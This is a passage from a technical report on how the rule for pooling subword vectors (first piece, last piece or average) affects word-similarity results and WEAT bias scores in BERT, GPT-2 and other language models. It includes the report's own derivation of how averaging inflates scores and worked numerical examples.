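They also found that the number of layers needed depends on how a model encodes position. Models with rotary encoding, which builds relative distance into the attention calculation, did most of the assembly within one to five layers. Models with a learned vector for each position, such as GPT-2, took five to ten. BLOOM, which uses a third method, fell in between. GPT-2's layer-8 peak in VAST fits this range, though the two studies measured different things. Words split into more pieces also take more layers.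 In Llama2-7B, two-piece words were mostly assembled by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, with the middle pieces passing information to the last.

All of these splits were artificial. The method needs an intact version of each word for comparison, so it can't include words that the tokenizer always splits, and Busigin and Pinter list proper names among the exclusions. Their results show how the mechanism works, but the failure rate for names that the tokenizer actually splits could be quite different.

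### Choosing the piece and the layer together

For a causal model, this work supports using the last piece's vector, taken from a layer high enough that the model has finished combining the pieces. At layer 0, that vector is only the last piece's input embedding, so the common worry that it doesn't represent the whole word applies there. Single-token words, by contrast, score best at layer 0 in VAST. No single layer is best for both kinds of word, so a test that mixes them at a single layer measures at least one kind below its best.

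The top layer is a poor default for either kind. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that training pushes the final vector towards whatever distinguishes the next token, which may have little to do with the meaning of the text so far. The paper studied sentences, but GPT-2's drop in the last layer suggests the same problem for words.

Using vectors from the middle layers helps only if they are suitable for cosine similarity. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, examined 25 models and found unusually large values in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The largest in Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. They also found that simple classifiers identified words best from the early layers and less well from later ones. This trend may not be steady in every model, and *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality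 in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating depth as a smooth progression from word form to meaning. Researchers therefore have to check the layer in each model they use and cannot assume that a choice made for GPT-2, such as layer 8, will suit another model.

In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025), Peng, Chai and Søgaard give the best evidence for averaging. They added the vectors of two pieces and compared the sum with the vector of the intact word, for 3,432 words in six models. The sum of two vectors points in the same direction as their average, so for cosine similarity the result also applies to averaging. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the sum closely matched the intact word's vector at most layers, even when the model processed each piece separately. In the Llama 3 models, the match was good only when the two pieces appeared together,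 and then mainly in the middle layers.

This supports averaging less than it seems to, because Peng and colleagues fitted a rotation that lined up the sums with the intact words before comparing them. A good match therefore shows that the sums are arranged among themselves much as the intact words are, but not that each sum lies near its own word's vector. WEAT applies no rotation, so if the two kinds of vector are rotated relative to each other, the cosine between, for example, an averaged split name and a single-token attribute word will be inaccurate. The match was also weaker for words with no meaningful parts, such as "limit", than for words like "prepared", and most split names have no meaningful parts.

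Last-token pooling has its own weakness because it depends entirely on one position. When Springer and colleagues added a random token to the end of each sentence, last-token pooling did badly, while averaging over a repeated copy of the sentence still did well. *PoolBench* (Ayushi Agarwal, 2026) found that averaging also beat the last token for whole passages in three causal models released in 2023 and 2024. We can infer little about names from that result, because a passage spreads its content over hundreds of tokens, whereas a split word isn't complete until its final piece.

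In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, the closest recent counterpart to VAST, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) took last-token vectors for 44,728 English words from Llama 3.1-8B and measured them along a learned pleasantness direction. The correlation with human ratings peaked at .71 at layer 6 of 32, close to where Kaplan and colleagues could best read out split words in Llama2-7B. This result shows that last-token vectors can work well in a newer model. Sun and colleagues did not report split and single-token words separately or try other pooling rules, so we can't tell whether averaging would have done worse.

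## Which pooling rule works best on tests of meaning and grammar?

Averaging the pieces' vectors usually does best on tests of meaning, and using the last piece's vector often does best on tests of grammar, but most studies left out at least one of the three common pooling rules. These studies compared the rules on tasks with known answers, such as judging how similar two words are or identifying a noun's grammatical case. Bias scores can't show which rule is most accurate because association tests have no correct answers.

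### Word similarity and the case for averaging

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) made an early argument for averaging in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*. They wanted one fixed vector per word from models like BERT, so that methods designed for GloVe would work on these vectors. They collected sentences containing each word, pooled the word's subword pieces within each sentence, and then combined the results across sentences. To pool the pieces, they tried the average, the maximum, the minimum and the last piece.

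They scored each rule on four standard sets totaling 4,917 word pairs, which people had rated for similarity or relatedness. The score was the Spearman correlation between the cosines and the ratings, which is 1 when both rank the pairs in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

Averaging the pieces did best on all four sets, and the same trend held for GPT-2, RoBERTa, XLNet and DistilBERT. With averaging and 100,000 sentences, the base version of BERT scored between .35 and .70 across the sets, and the 12-layer GPT-2 scored between .31 and .64. Words in sentences also did much better than bare words, which is a reason for caution about bias software that passes bare words to the model.

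Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) cited this result in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* as their reason for keeping averaging and dropping the other three rules from their own comparison. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Bommasani and colleagues did not test using only the first piece, and few of their words were split. Garí Soler and colleagues found that BERT leaves both words whole in 96% of the pairs in SimLex-999 and 95% of those in WS353, two of the four test sets. Every rule gives the same cosine for those pairs, so for BERT the ranking of the rules on SimLex-999 depends on about 40 of its 999 pairs.

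The GPT-2 result also seems to contradict VAST, where last-token pooling beat averaging. The choice of layer may explain this. In the tests by Bommasani and colleagues, the 12-layer GPT-2 did best at layer 2 or below on three of the four sets. At that depth, the last piece's vector contains little or nothing about the earlier pieces, so an average covers more of the word. VAST's split words did best in much higher layers, after attention had combined the pieces. VAST is also much stronger evidence on this question because it tested thousands of split words.

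### Pairs with no, one or two split words

Garí Soler and colleagues built the SPLIT-SIM dataset to make up for the shortage of split words. It has about 100,000 word pairs, with equal numbers in which BERT's tokenizer splits neither word, one word or both. The tokenizer keeps both "accordion" and "guitar" whole. It splits "ashtray" into "ash" and "##tray" but keeps its partner "weather" whole, and it splits both "tomfoolery" and "loafing". The pairs are also divided into nouns and verbs with one meaning and nouns and verbs with several.

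The reference similarities come from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree of categories. For two meanings $s_1$ and $s_2$, whose most specific shared category is $c$, the similarity is

$$\text{sim}(s_1,s_2) = \frac{2\,\text{depth}(c)}{\text{depth}(s_1)+\text{depth}(s_2)}$$

Depth is the distance from the top of the tree, so two words score high when they share a narrow category. "Accordion" and "guitar" score 0.80, and "ashtray" and "weather" score 0.24. The score is a rough substitute for human judgment. It correlates with people's ratings at 0.55 on the nouns in SimLex-999.

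For each word, Garí Soler and colleagues took ten sentences from web text, pooled the vectors of the word's pieces in each sentence, and averaged the ten results. They compared plain averaging with length-weighted averaging and with using only the longest piece. The table gives BERT's Spearman correlations with the reference similarities, using the best layer in each case.

| Words | Neither split | One split, average | One split, longest piece | Both split, average | Both split, longest piece |
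|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, one meaning | .49 | .41 | .28 | .43 | .26 |
| Verbs, one meaning | .43 | .33 | .26 | .41 | .32 |
| Nouns, several meanings | .38 | .38 | .28 | .41 | .25 |
| Verbs, several meanings | .37 | .34 | .25 | .33 | .24 |

Averaging the pieces' vectors beats using only the longest piece's vector in every comparison, by .07 to .17. For BERT, the length-weighted average is never better than the plain average, but it is at most .04 worse.

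No experiment on SPLIT-SIM tested first-token or last-token pooling directly, but one bears on the choice. Garí Soler and colleagues took words with no meaningful parts and left either the first or the last piece out of BERT's average. Leaving out the first piece gave the better result in eight of 12 comparisons, and leaving out the last piece did so in three. The first piece therefore seems to contribute least, even though it is usually the longest. This counts against first-token pooling in BERT, probably for names too, since most split names also have no meaningful parts.

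Split words are also rarer, which could explain their lower scores. Among nouns with one meaning, the words in unsplit pairs are typically about 160 times as common as those in pairs where both are split. Garí Soler and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only words that occur between about 180 and 5,600 times per billion, which cut the difference to about four times. BERT's correlations with averaging were then:

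| Words | Neither split | One split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, one meaning | .52 | .47 | .44 |
| Verbs, one meaning | .53 | .39 | .42 |
| Nouns, several meanings | .39 | .45 | .41 |
| Verbs, several meanings | .46 | .39 | .39 |

Splitting still goes with lower scores in three of the four groups, and Garí Soler and colleagues conclude that it harms the vectors of many words. They have no firm explanation for the exception, nouns with several meanings. In the other groups, splitting may not be the whole cause. They also tested CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that builds each word's input from its characters and never splits it, and its correlations on the same nouns with one meaning still fell from .52 to .49 and .47. Something else must make these words harder, perhaps the remaining difference in frequency.

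### Why cosines for split and unsplit pairs are not comparable

With averaged BERT vectors, pairs of two split words had clearly higher cosines than other pairs, which is the most important result for bias tests. Pairs with one split word had the lowest cosines, by a small margin. The reference similarities have the same distribution whether a pair has zero, one or two split words, so pairs of two split words are not closer in meaning. The other models showed the same pattern, though it was weaker for nouns in XLNet.

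An invented example shows how this can go unnoticed. Suppose three unsplit pairs have reference similarities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a model gives them cosines of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Three split pairs have the same reference similarities but cosines of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The model ranks the pairs within each group perfectly, so the Spearman correlation for each group is 1. Across all six pairs, the correlation is only 0.48, because the least similar split pair has a higher cosine than the most similar unsplit pair.

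In SPLIT-SIM, BERT with averaging scores .49, .41 and .43 on the three groups of nouns with one meaning, but only .38 on all of them together. Part of that drop comes from having to use one layer for all three groups. Mixing the groups can also reverse the ranking of the pooling rules. In XLNet, averaging beats the longest piece on both groups of these nouns that contain split words (.46 against .44, and .46 against .39), but the longest piece is slightly ahead over the whole set (.42 against .41).

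Garí Soler and colleagues also found the problem in a second task, which is to judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. They trained a classifier only on pairs of single-token words, with the cosine between the two vectors as its only input. In effect, it learned a cosine threshold above which the meanings count as the same, and that threshold was far too low for split words. Of 97 split pairs with different meanings, the classifier using averaged BERT vectors got only 18 right.

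The causes are only partly clear. Garí Soler and colleagues suggest that the pieces BERT marks with two hash signs lie closer together because they occur in similar positions. But in BERT's input layer, random pairs of these pieces have an average similarity of 0.46, only slightly above the 0.44 for other pairs. Averaging several vectors can also raise cosines by itself. Neither explanation covers CharacterBERT, which has no pieces to average but still gave higher cosines to pairs that BERT would split. Word rarity may therefore play a part, and if so, changing the pooling rule would not remove the whole effect.

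They advise against comparing cosines across these groups, but an association test does this whenever its word lists mix split and single-token words. If a name is split, its cosines with split attribute words will tend to be higher than those with single-token ones. If the pleasant list contains more split words than the unpleasant list, the name could then look more pleasant regardless of the model's associations with it.

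### Why the last piece does better on grammar

Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) ran the broadest comparison of the rules, in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*. They tested nine rules in nine languages on two multilingual models, mBERT (a version of BERT) and XLM-RoBERTa. The rules were the first piece, the last piece, the average, the maximum, the sum, learned attention, two ways of combining a couple of pieces, and a small neural network that reads the pieces in order. For each rule, they trained a small classifier on the resulting word vectors without changing the language model. All the figures below are for mBERT at layer 6.

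| Task | First | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish, case of nouns | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 |
| Czech, gender of adjectives | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 |
| English, form of verbs | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 |
| Arabic, case of nouns | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| Korean, parts of speech | 84.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| English, parts of speech | 95.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| English, named entities | 91.0 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

Finnish marks case with endings, which explains the Finnish result. "Talo" means "house" and "talossa" means "in the house". If the tokenizer cuts off the ending, only the last piece identifies the case by itself. mBERT is bidirectional, so the first piece's vector could include information about the ending, but its score of 33.0 shows that it contains little of that information by layer 6. At lower layers, where attention has spread less of it, the last piece is up to eight times as accurate as the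 first.

In both models, the last piece beat the first on 13 of the 14 grammatical tasks, all except Arabic case. Ács and colleagues point out that modern Arabic often drops the case ending, so the first piece, which is next to the preceding word, may be a better clue. They say their sample is too small to be sure.

The choice between the last piece and the average is less clear. In mBERT, the last piece did better on 11 of the 14 grammatical tasks. In XLM-RoBERTa, each rule did better on six, and they tied on two. Many of these differences are small. Each task had only 200 test sentences, so the difference between 90.7 and 88.1 for Finnish case amounts to about five sentences. Learned attention had the best overall record on grammar, although its lead over most other rules was not statistically significant. It gave the most weight to the last piece in more than 80% of words.

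Named-entity recognition, the task most relevant to the names in bias tests, depends much less on the pooling rule. Using a word's first piece scored higher than using its last in every language and both models, but never by more than 0.7 points. Apparently, any of these rules can produce a vector that shows a word is a name. A bias test requires the vector to distinguish one name from another, which is harder.

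The pooling rule also affects fewer words in English, where mBERT's tokenizer splits 14.3% of words, compared with 67.3% in Finnish. The choice can still matter for English bias tests, because a list of uncommon names can have a far higher split rate than ordinary English text.

### How training can hide the differences

Differences between pooling rules are usually much smaller when researchers train the whole model on the task. In *LAMB*, McCarthy (2026) compared first-token, last-token and attention pooling in Latin with 15 bidirectional models, including the recent ModernBERT and mmBERT. The rule had no detectable overall effect on part-of-speech tagging and little effect on named-entity recognition. It did affect the tagging of grammatical features, by an amount that varied between models. These results differ from the Finnish one, although Latin also puts most of its grammar in word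 endings. McCarthy suggests that training may make the vectors depend less on which piece they belong to and more on the context.

Event detection shows the limits of this adjustment. Agarwal and colleagues trained a multilingual model to find event words in English and then tested it in other languages. On one Arabic dataset, first-token pooling scored 42.0, averaging 44.3, last-token pooling 53.3 and learned attention 58.0. When they trained on Arabic as well, the difference between the best and worst rules shrank from 16 points to 2.5. A model trained only on English learns to use the part of the word that tends to carry the meaning in English, but in Arabic a different part often carries it. In Korean, first-token pooling did better than last-token pooling, scoring 65.4 against 40.4 after training on English.

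Bias tests use vectors from models without this training, so a small effect of pooling in a fully trained system is weak evidence that pooling matters little in those tests. Ács and colleagues left the language model unchanged, so their results are a better guide.

### Evidence from newer causal models

*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) covers several newer models, but it tests pooling over whole texts rather than the pieces of a word. On a test of sentence similarity, averaging beat the last token by .62 to .29 in Qwen 2.5, .64 to .51 in Mistral-7B and .62 to .02 in Llama 3 8B. The last token did better when the task was to predict the next token. For Llama 3, the correct token was among the top ten guesses 91% of the time with the last token's vector and 56% with the average. The best rule still depends on the task in these models, but results for whole texts are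 weak evidence about which rule works best for split words.

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) is more relevant to names, because it examines how well the internal vectors of GPT-2, Mistral 7B and several Llama models identify the person or thing that a name refers to. Replacing last-token vectors with averages gave nearly identical trends. The main exception was layer 0 of Llama-2 7B, where averaging did better, probably because the average includes more of the name's spelling. This fits the explanation above for GPT-2's word-similarity scores, since averaging helps most before attention has combined the pieces.

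Li and Subramani used the last subword token for all 25 of their models, including BERT, without running a new comparison. They chose it because earlier work suggested that it holds the word's meaning, but much of that work was on causal models. For BERT, Garí Soler and colleagues' results support averaging at least as strongly.

### Why accuracy does not validate a bias score

No rule is best across all of these tasks, languages, layers and models. For an English bias test on BERT, averaging is a reasonable choice, and using only the first piece is hard to justify. For a causal model, there is a stronger case for using the last piece once the layer is high enough, though averaging may give much the same answer. Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least three rules because the choice can change a study's conclusions.

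Even the most accurate rule could give a misleading bias score. SPLIT-SIM contains no proper nouns, so success on it doesn't show that a rule works for names. Its correlations also measure how well a model ranks pairs. As the invented example shows, a model can rank the pairs within each group perfectly while all of one group's cosines are too high. A bias test depends on whether the errors affect the two groups of people equally. A rule that is slightly inaccurate for everyone may distort the score less than one that is accurate for common names and poor for rare ones.

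Bommasani and colleagues also measured bias in their averaged vectors, the best of which had beaten the older methods GloVe and Word2Vec on word similarity. They used several published measures of gender, racial and religious bias, none of them WEAT, and covered 3,542 combinations of model, layer, measure and word list. The measures gave conflicting results about which layers were more biased, even when applied to the same vectors.

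## How does the pooling rule enter the bias score?

The pooling rule affects a WEAT result only through split words. First-token and last-token pooling give a split word the association score of a single piece. Averaging combines the scores of all the pieces but gives more weight to pieces with longer vectors, and the result is larger than an ordinary average of the scores. The derivation below is this report's own, but it starts from a step that *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses to prove some general properties of WEAT.

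### The score of an averaged word

Scale every attribute vector to length 1, then average those in $A$ to get $\hat a$ and those in $B$ to get $\hat b$. Schröder and colleagues showed that the attribute words affect a word's score only through the difference $\delta = \hat a - \hat b$:

$$s(w,A,B) = \frac{w\cdot\delta}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

If $A$ holds pleasant words and $B$ unpleasant ones, $\delta$ is the direction from unpleasant to pleasant, and the score measures how far the word's vector leans that way.

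Now let $w$ be the average of $m$ pieces with vectors $h_1, \dots, h_m$. Cosines ignore length, so the sum of the pieces gives the same score as their average. The dot product of that sum with $\delta$ is the total of the pieces' own dot products, and each of those equals the piece's length times its score. Therefore

$$s(e_{\text{avg}},A,B) = \frac{\sum_j \lVert h_j\rVert\, s(h_j,A,B)}{\big\lVert \sum_j h_j \big\rVert}$$

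The invented vectors for "Johanson", (4, −1) for "Johan" and (0, 3) for "##son", illustrate the formula. If the only attribute words are "love", at (1, 0), and "death", at (0, 1), then $\delta$ is (1, −1).

| Rule | Word vector | Association score |
|---|---|---|
| First-token | (4, −1) | 1.21 |
| Last-token | (0, 3) | −1.00 |
| Average | (2, 1) | 0.45 |

The mean of 1.21 and −1.00 is 0.11, but averaging the vectors gives 0.45, partly because the vector for "Johan" is longer (4.12 versus 3).

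The lengths of the piece vectors can decide the sign of a word's bias score. Suppose one piece's vector has length 10 and a score of −0.02, the other's has length 1 and a score of 0.06, and the cosine between them is 0.5. The mean of the two scores is 0.02, but the score of the averaged vector is −0.013. Differences in length may be large in practice. If one piece of a word has one of the huge values that Li and Subramani found in some models' middle layers, and the others don't, the averaged vector will point in almost the same direction as that piece's vector.

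All the weights in the formula are positive, so if every piece of a word leans towards $A$, the averaged word does too. The rules can give a word scores of opposite sign only if its pieces have scores of opposite sign. The effect size $d$ can change sign even when every piece leans towards $A$, because it compares two groups. Suppose every word in $X$ scores 0.05 under both rules, and every word in $Y$ has a first piece that scores 0.04 and a last piece that scores 0.06. Then $d$ is positive with first-token pooling and negative with last-token pooling.

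Split attribute words work the same way. If a target word has two pieces and an attribute word has three, averaging uses all six pairwise cosines, each weighted by the lengths of the two piece vectors. A split attribute word changes $\delta$, and therefore the score of every target word, including the single-token ones.

The formula also covers the other weighted averages, such as the rarity-weighted one, once each piece's length is multiplied by its weight. It doesn't cover maximum pooling, which isn't a weighted average. The formula also depends on WEAT's use of mean cosines. *Measuring Biases of Word Embeddings* (Azarpanah and Farhadloo, 2021) tested other distances and other summaries, and the results changed even for models with one fixed vector per word. In word2vec, two of the three tests comparing European American and African American names were no longer significant when the mean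 cosine was replaced with the minimum.

### The inflation factor

The weights in the formula add up to more than 1 unless all the pieces point the same way. Pieces that point in different directions partly cancel, so their sum is shorter than their combined lengths. Dividing by this shorter length inflates the score. The inflation factor is

$$g = \frac{\sum_j \lVert h_j\rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_j h_j\big\rVert}$$

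and the averaged word's score is $g$ times the length-weighted mean of its pieces' scores.

If the $m$ pieces all have length 1 and every pair has cosine $r$, the squared length of the sum is $m + m(m-1)r$, which gives

$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(m-1)r}{m}}}$$

| Pieces | $r$ = 0 | $r$ = 0.5 | $r$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.414 | 1.155 | 1.026 |
| 3 | 1.732 | 1.225 | 1.035 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 1.265 | 1.040 |

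When a word has two pieces and $r$ = 0.5, averaging gives it a score 15.5% higher than the mean of its pieces' scores, a factor of 1.155. When the target and attribute words are both split, the mean of their piece-to-piece cosines is multiplied by a factor for each word. For a two-piece target and a three-piece attribute word, with $r$ = 0.5 within each, the cosine between the words is 1.155 × 1.225 = 1.41 times the mean of the six piece-to-piece cosines.

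This happens because averaging the subword vectors cancels what is specific to each one and keeps what they share. The average is therefore closer than a typical subword vector to any vector that all of them slightly resemble.

Averaging can therefore reverse a result on which first-token and last-token pooling agree. Suppose again that every word in $X$ is a single token with a score of 0.05, and that every word in $Y$ has two pieces, which score 0.048 and 0.049. First-token and last-token pooling both put $X$ slightly ahead. With $r$ = 0.5, each averaged $Y$ word scores 0.0485 × 1.155 = 0.056, which puts $Y$ ahead.

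### A test in which the rules disagree

A small invented test shows how the choice can affect $d$. The two words in $X$ are single tokens that score 0.02 and 0.01. The two words in $Y$ each have two pieces of equal length, with $r$ = 0.5. The first word's pieces score 0.04 and −0.06, and the second word's score 0.03 and −0.03.

With averaging, the first $Y$ word's mean piece score is −0.01, and multiplying by the inflation factor gives −0.0115. The second $Y$ word's piece scores cancel, so it scores 0. The standard deviation is the sample version, which divides by three for four words. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) gives this version for WEAT.

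| Rule | Scores in $X$ | Scores in $Y$ | Gap between means | Standard deviation | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.03 | −0.0200 | 0.0129 | −1.55 |
| Average | 0.02, 0.01 | −0.0115, 0 | 0.0208 | 0.0135 | 1.54 |
| Last-token | 0.02, 0.01 | −0.06, −0.03 | 0.0600 | 0.0370 | 1.62 |

These effects are all large by the usual standard. First-token pooling associates $Y$ with $A$, while the other two rules associate $X$ with $A$. The inflation factor has almost no effect on this reversal, since the average would give 1.55 without it instead of 1.54. The reversal comes from the negative scores of the last pieces, which first-token pooling ignores.

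Four words are too few for a significant result. But with eight words on each side and the same pattern of scores, averaging and last-token pooling would both give the lowest possible p-value, and first-token pooling would give an equally extreme result in the opposite direction.

The numbers are invented to make the rules disagree, so they don't show how often this happens with real models. But the rules can disagree without large or unusual scores, since no piece in the test scores more than 0.06 in either direction.

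### Why tiny differences can give a large effect size

In the toy test, the last-token gap is about three times the averaged gap, but the effect size $d$ barely changes because it divides the gap by the standard deviation of the scores, which grows almost as much. Dividing every score in the table by 100 would leave all three values of $d$ the same, even though the largest gap would then be 0.0006. A large $d$ therefore doesn't show that the cosines differ by much.

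The spread of the scores also affects $d$, even when the gap stays fixed. If $X$ scores 0.02 and 0.02 and $Y$ scores 0 and 0, $d$ is 1.73, the maximum for four words with this standard deviation. If $X$ scores 0.04 and 0 and $Y$ scores 0.02 and −0.02, the gap is still 0.02 but $d$ drops to 0.77. A pooling rule can therefore change $d$ without changing either group's average, by making the scores within a group more similar or more spread out.

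Schröder and colleagues saw something similar with real vectors. They compared stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using two selections of titles. The selection that separated the two groups more clearly had the lower effect size. They also proved that $d$ reaches its limits of −2 and 2 (if the standard deviation divides by the number of words) only when all words in each group have the same score.

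First-token pooling in a causal model can reduce the spread of scores within a group, because names with the same first piece get the same vector when placed in the same template. If every name in $X$ began with one piece and every name in $Y$ with another, each group would have a single score, and $d$ would be at its maximum however small the difference between the two scores. If all the names in both groups began with the same piece, every score would be equal and $d$ would be zero divided by zero. Software might then return an error, or an arbitrary number if rounding left tiny differences. Real lists are unlikely to be this uniform, but even a few shared first pieces within a group would reduce the spread.

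For a given variance within the groups, a larger difference between them gives a larger $d$. But $d$ also depends on that variance, so it should not be read as the size of a bias. *The SAME score* (2022), a paper that proposes an alternative to WEAT, overstates this point when it says that $d$ depends on the variance and not on the difference. Reporting the gap in cosines next to $d$ would show whether a disagreement between two pooling rules concerns a gap of 0.06 or 0.0006.

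### Vectors that share a direction

Cosine differences are often tiny in language models because the vectors crowd together, a property called anisotropy. If word vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine between two random words would be 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found much higher averages in almost every layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. The vectors occupy a narrow cone, as if each were the sum of one large shared vector and a smaller one of its own.

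In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured top-layer averages of 0.821 for BERT, 0.954 for RoBERTa and 0.997 for GPT-2. The standard deviation of the GPT-2 cosines was only 0.003, so an effect size computed from them depends on differences in the third decimal place.

The average cosine varies among newer models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 causal models using text in ten languages. The average reached 0.99 in some layers of OPT and Qwen3, but peaked at 0.86 in the smallest BLOOM model, which Husse and Spitz used. In OPT, Qwen3 and most of the BLOOM models, it stayed high through the middle layers and fell sharply in the last two, whereas in GPT-2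 it is highest at the top. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last token's vector across different prompts and reports averages of only about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model, and about 0.8 for Pythia.

Anisotropy means that all vectors are close together, so the pieces of a word usually are too, which makes $r$ high and the inflation factor small. In GPT-2's top layer, $r$ = 0.997 gives a factor of 1.0008 for two pieces, so the average of piece vectors of similar length scores almost exactly the mean of their scores. But anisotropy also shrinks the spread of the scores, so small differences between pieces can still have a large effect on $d$.

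The shared direction doesn't necessarily bias the test. Ethayarajh corrected for it by subtracting the average cosine between random words from each similarity. WEAT makes a similar correction automatically, because it subtracts the mean similarity to $B$ from the mean similarity to $A$, which cancels any amount common to both. The shared direction becomes a problem when its contribution is larger for some words than for others.

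Ono and colleagues tested how much this matters by whitening the vectors, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction. They averaged the pieces of split words and ran ten WEAT tests on each of seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost their significance after whitening and 10 became significant. On GPT-2, the score for the test of instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words went from −0.87 to 1.05, which is the expected direction. GPT-2's correlation with human similarity ratings of the word pairs in WordSim-353 also rose from .263 to .620, which is good evidence that its original cosines were a poor measure of meaning.

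Splitting can't fully explain these changes. Eight of the 12 results that lost significance came from tests comparing European American and African American names, which may be split unequally. But two of those eight came from GloVe and word2vec, which never split words and so involve no pooling. In GloVe, whitening reduced $d$ on the largest of these tests from 0.95 to 0.24.

### How unequal splitting shifts the comparison

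Averaging can make the shared part uneven. Suppose that any two pieces from different words have a baseline cosine $c$, plus a small amount that depends on their meanings. For two averaged words, the inflation factors multiply the baseline, so a split pair has a higher baseline cosine than an unsplit pair. Let $g_X$ be the mean inflation factor of the words in $X$, counting single-token words as 1, and define $g_Y$, $g_A$ and $g_B$ in the same way. The baseline then adds $c\,g_w(g_A - g_B)$ to the score of a target word $w$, where $g_w$ is that word's own factor. Subtracting the mean for $Y$ from the mean for $X$ leaves

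$$c\,(g_X - g_Y)(g_A - g_B)$$

in the numerator of $d$. This amount has nothing to do with what the words mean. It is zero if the two target lists have the same mean factor, and also if the two attribute lists do. The artefact therefore requires an imbalance on both sides of the test.

In an extreme case, all the words in $X$ and $A$ are single tokens and all the words in $Y$ and $B$ have two pieces. With $c$ and $r$ both 0.5, the artefact is 0.5 × (−0.155) × (−0.155) = 0.012, more than half the gap that averaging produced in the toy test. It makes $X$ look closer to $A$, and $Y$ closer to $B$, only because split words resemble other split words. If the split words were in $A$ instead of $B$, the artefact would have the opposite sign.

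The artefact is largest when the vectors are only moderately crowded. If the extreme lists stay the same and two pieces of one word are no more alike than any other two pieces, so that $r = c$, the artefact is 0.008 at $c$ = 0.6, roughly the level in GPT-2's lower and middle layers. In the top layer, it is 0.002 for BERT ($c$ = 0.821) and less than a millionth for GPT-2 ($c$ = 0.997). The spread of the scores also shrinks as $c$ rises, but more slowly than the artefact, so this problem should be negligible in GPT-2's top layer.

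Inflation causes a second problem, which can arise when only the target lists are imbalanced. Averaging inflates a split word's whole score, including any lean towards $A$ that all the target words share. If every piece and every single-token word scores 0.05, perhaps because $A$ contains more common words, then a two-piece word with $r$ = 0.5 scores 0.058. A group with more split names will seem to lean further towards $A$, although its pieces lean no further than the other group's words. First-token and last-token pooling avoid both problems because they don't combine vectors.

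The inflation factor doesn't explain every measured pattern. It implies that pairs with one split word should have cosines between those of pairs with none and pairs with two. But in SPLIT-SIM, Garí Soler and colleagues found that pairs with one split word had the lowest cosines. Something else must also separate split words from single-token words.

The need for a double imbalance doesn't depend on knowing what that is. Suppose only that the average cosine is $k_0$ for pairs with no split word, $k_1$ for pairs with one and $k_2$ for pairs with two, regardless of meaning. If $p_X$ is the split rate of list $X$, and so on for the other lists, the numerator of $d$ gains

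$$(p_X - p_Y)(p_A - p_B)(k_0 - 2k_1 + k_2)$$

If all split words have the same inflation factor, inflation alone would make the last bracket positive, and low cosines for mixed pairs make it larger. For example, suppose the average cosine is 0.50 for pairs of whole words, 0.48 for mixed pairs and 0.58 for pairs of split words, which is the ranking Garí Soler and colleagues observed. The bracket is then 0.12. If 10% of the names in $X$ and 60% of those in $Y$ are split, and 10% of the words in $A$ and 40% of those in $B$ are split, the artefact is 0.018. These averages are invented, so the effect in a real bias test could be quite different in size.

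This version of the formula also applies to first-token and last-token pooling. These rules have no inflation factor, but a fragment's vector may still be systematically closer to other fragments' vectors than to those of whole words.

The choice of pooling rule can't change the bias score when every word in a test is a single token. Husse and Spitz found that uncased BERT's vocabulary contains every word in the test that measures how male and female names associate with career and family. Any difference between pooling rules on this test with that model would therefore point to an error in the code.

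## Does the pooling rule change measured bias in practice?

Husse and Spitz made the most direct comparison of the three pooling rules on real bias tests. In their published scores, the choice of rule changes the results of many individual tests. In GPT-2, for example, switching from the first subword token to the last changes a disability score from 0.76 to −0.73. Their conclusion that the choice "does not seem to have an impact on the detected biases" is therefore wrong for many individual tests. It is more accurate for averages over many tests, where shifts in opposite directions cancel.

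### How the comparison worked

Husse and Spitz ran eight tests on four models that split words: the cased base version of BERT, the small version of GPT-2, and the smallest versions of OPT (125 million parameters) and BLOOM (560 million). They took every vector from the top layer. They also tested ELMo, which produces one vector per word and so needs no pooling.

| Test | Target lists | Attribute lists | Target words per list |
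|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 |
| Race | European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 |
| Career | Male names, female names | Career, family | 8 |
| Illness | Words for mental illness, words for physical illness | Temporary, permanent | 6 |
| Occupations | Male names, female names | Stereotypically male jobs, stereotypically female jobs | 26 |
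| Disability | Recommended phrases, discouraged phrases | Positive traits, negative traits | 23 |
| Intersectional | European American men's names, African American women's names | Stereotypes of each group | 12 |
| Emergent intersectional | The same names | A shorter list of the same stereotypes | 12 |

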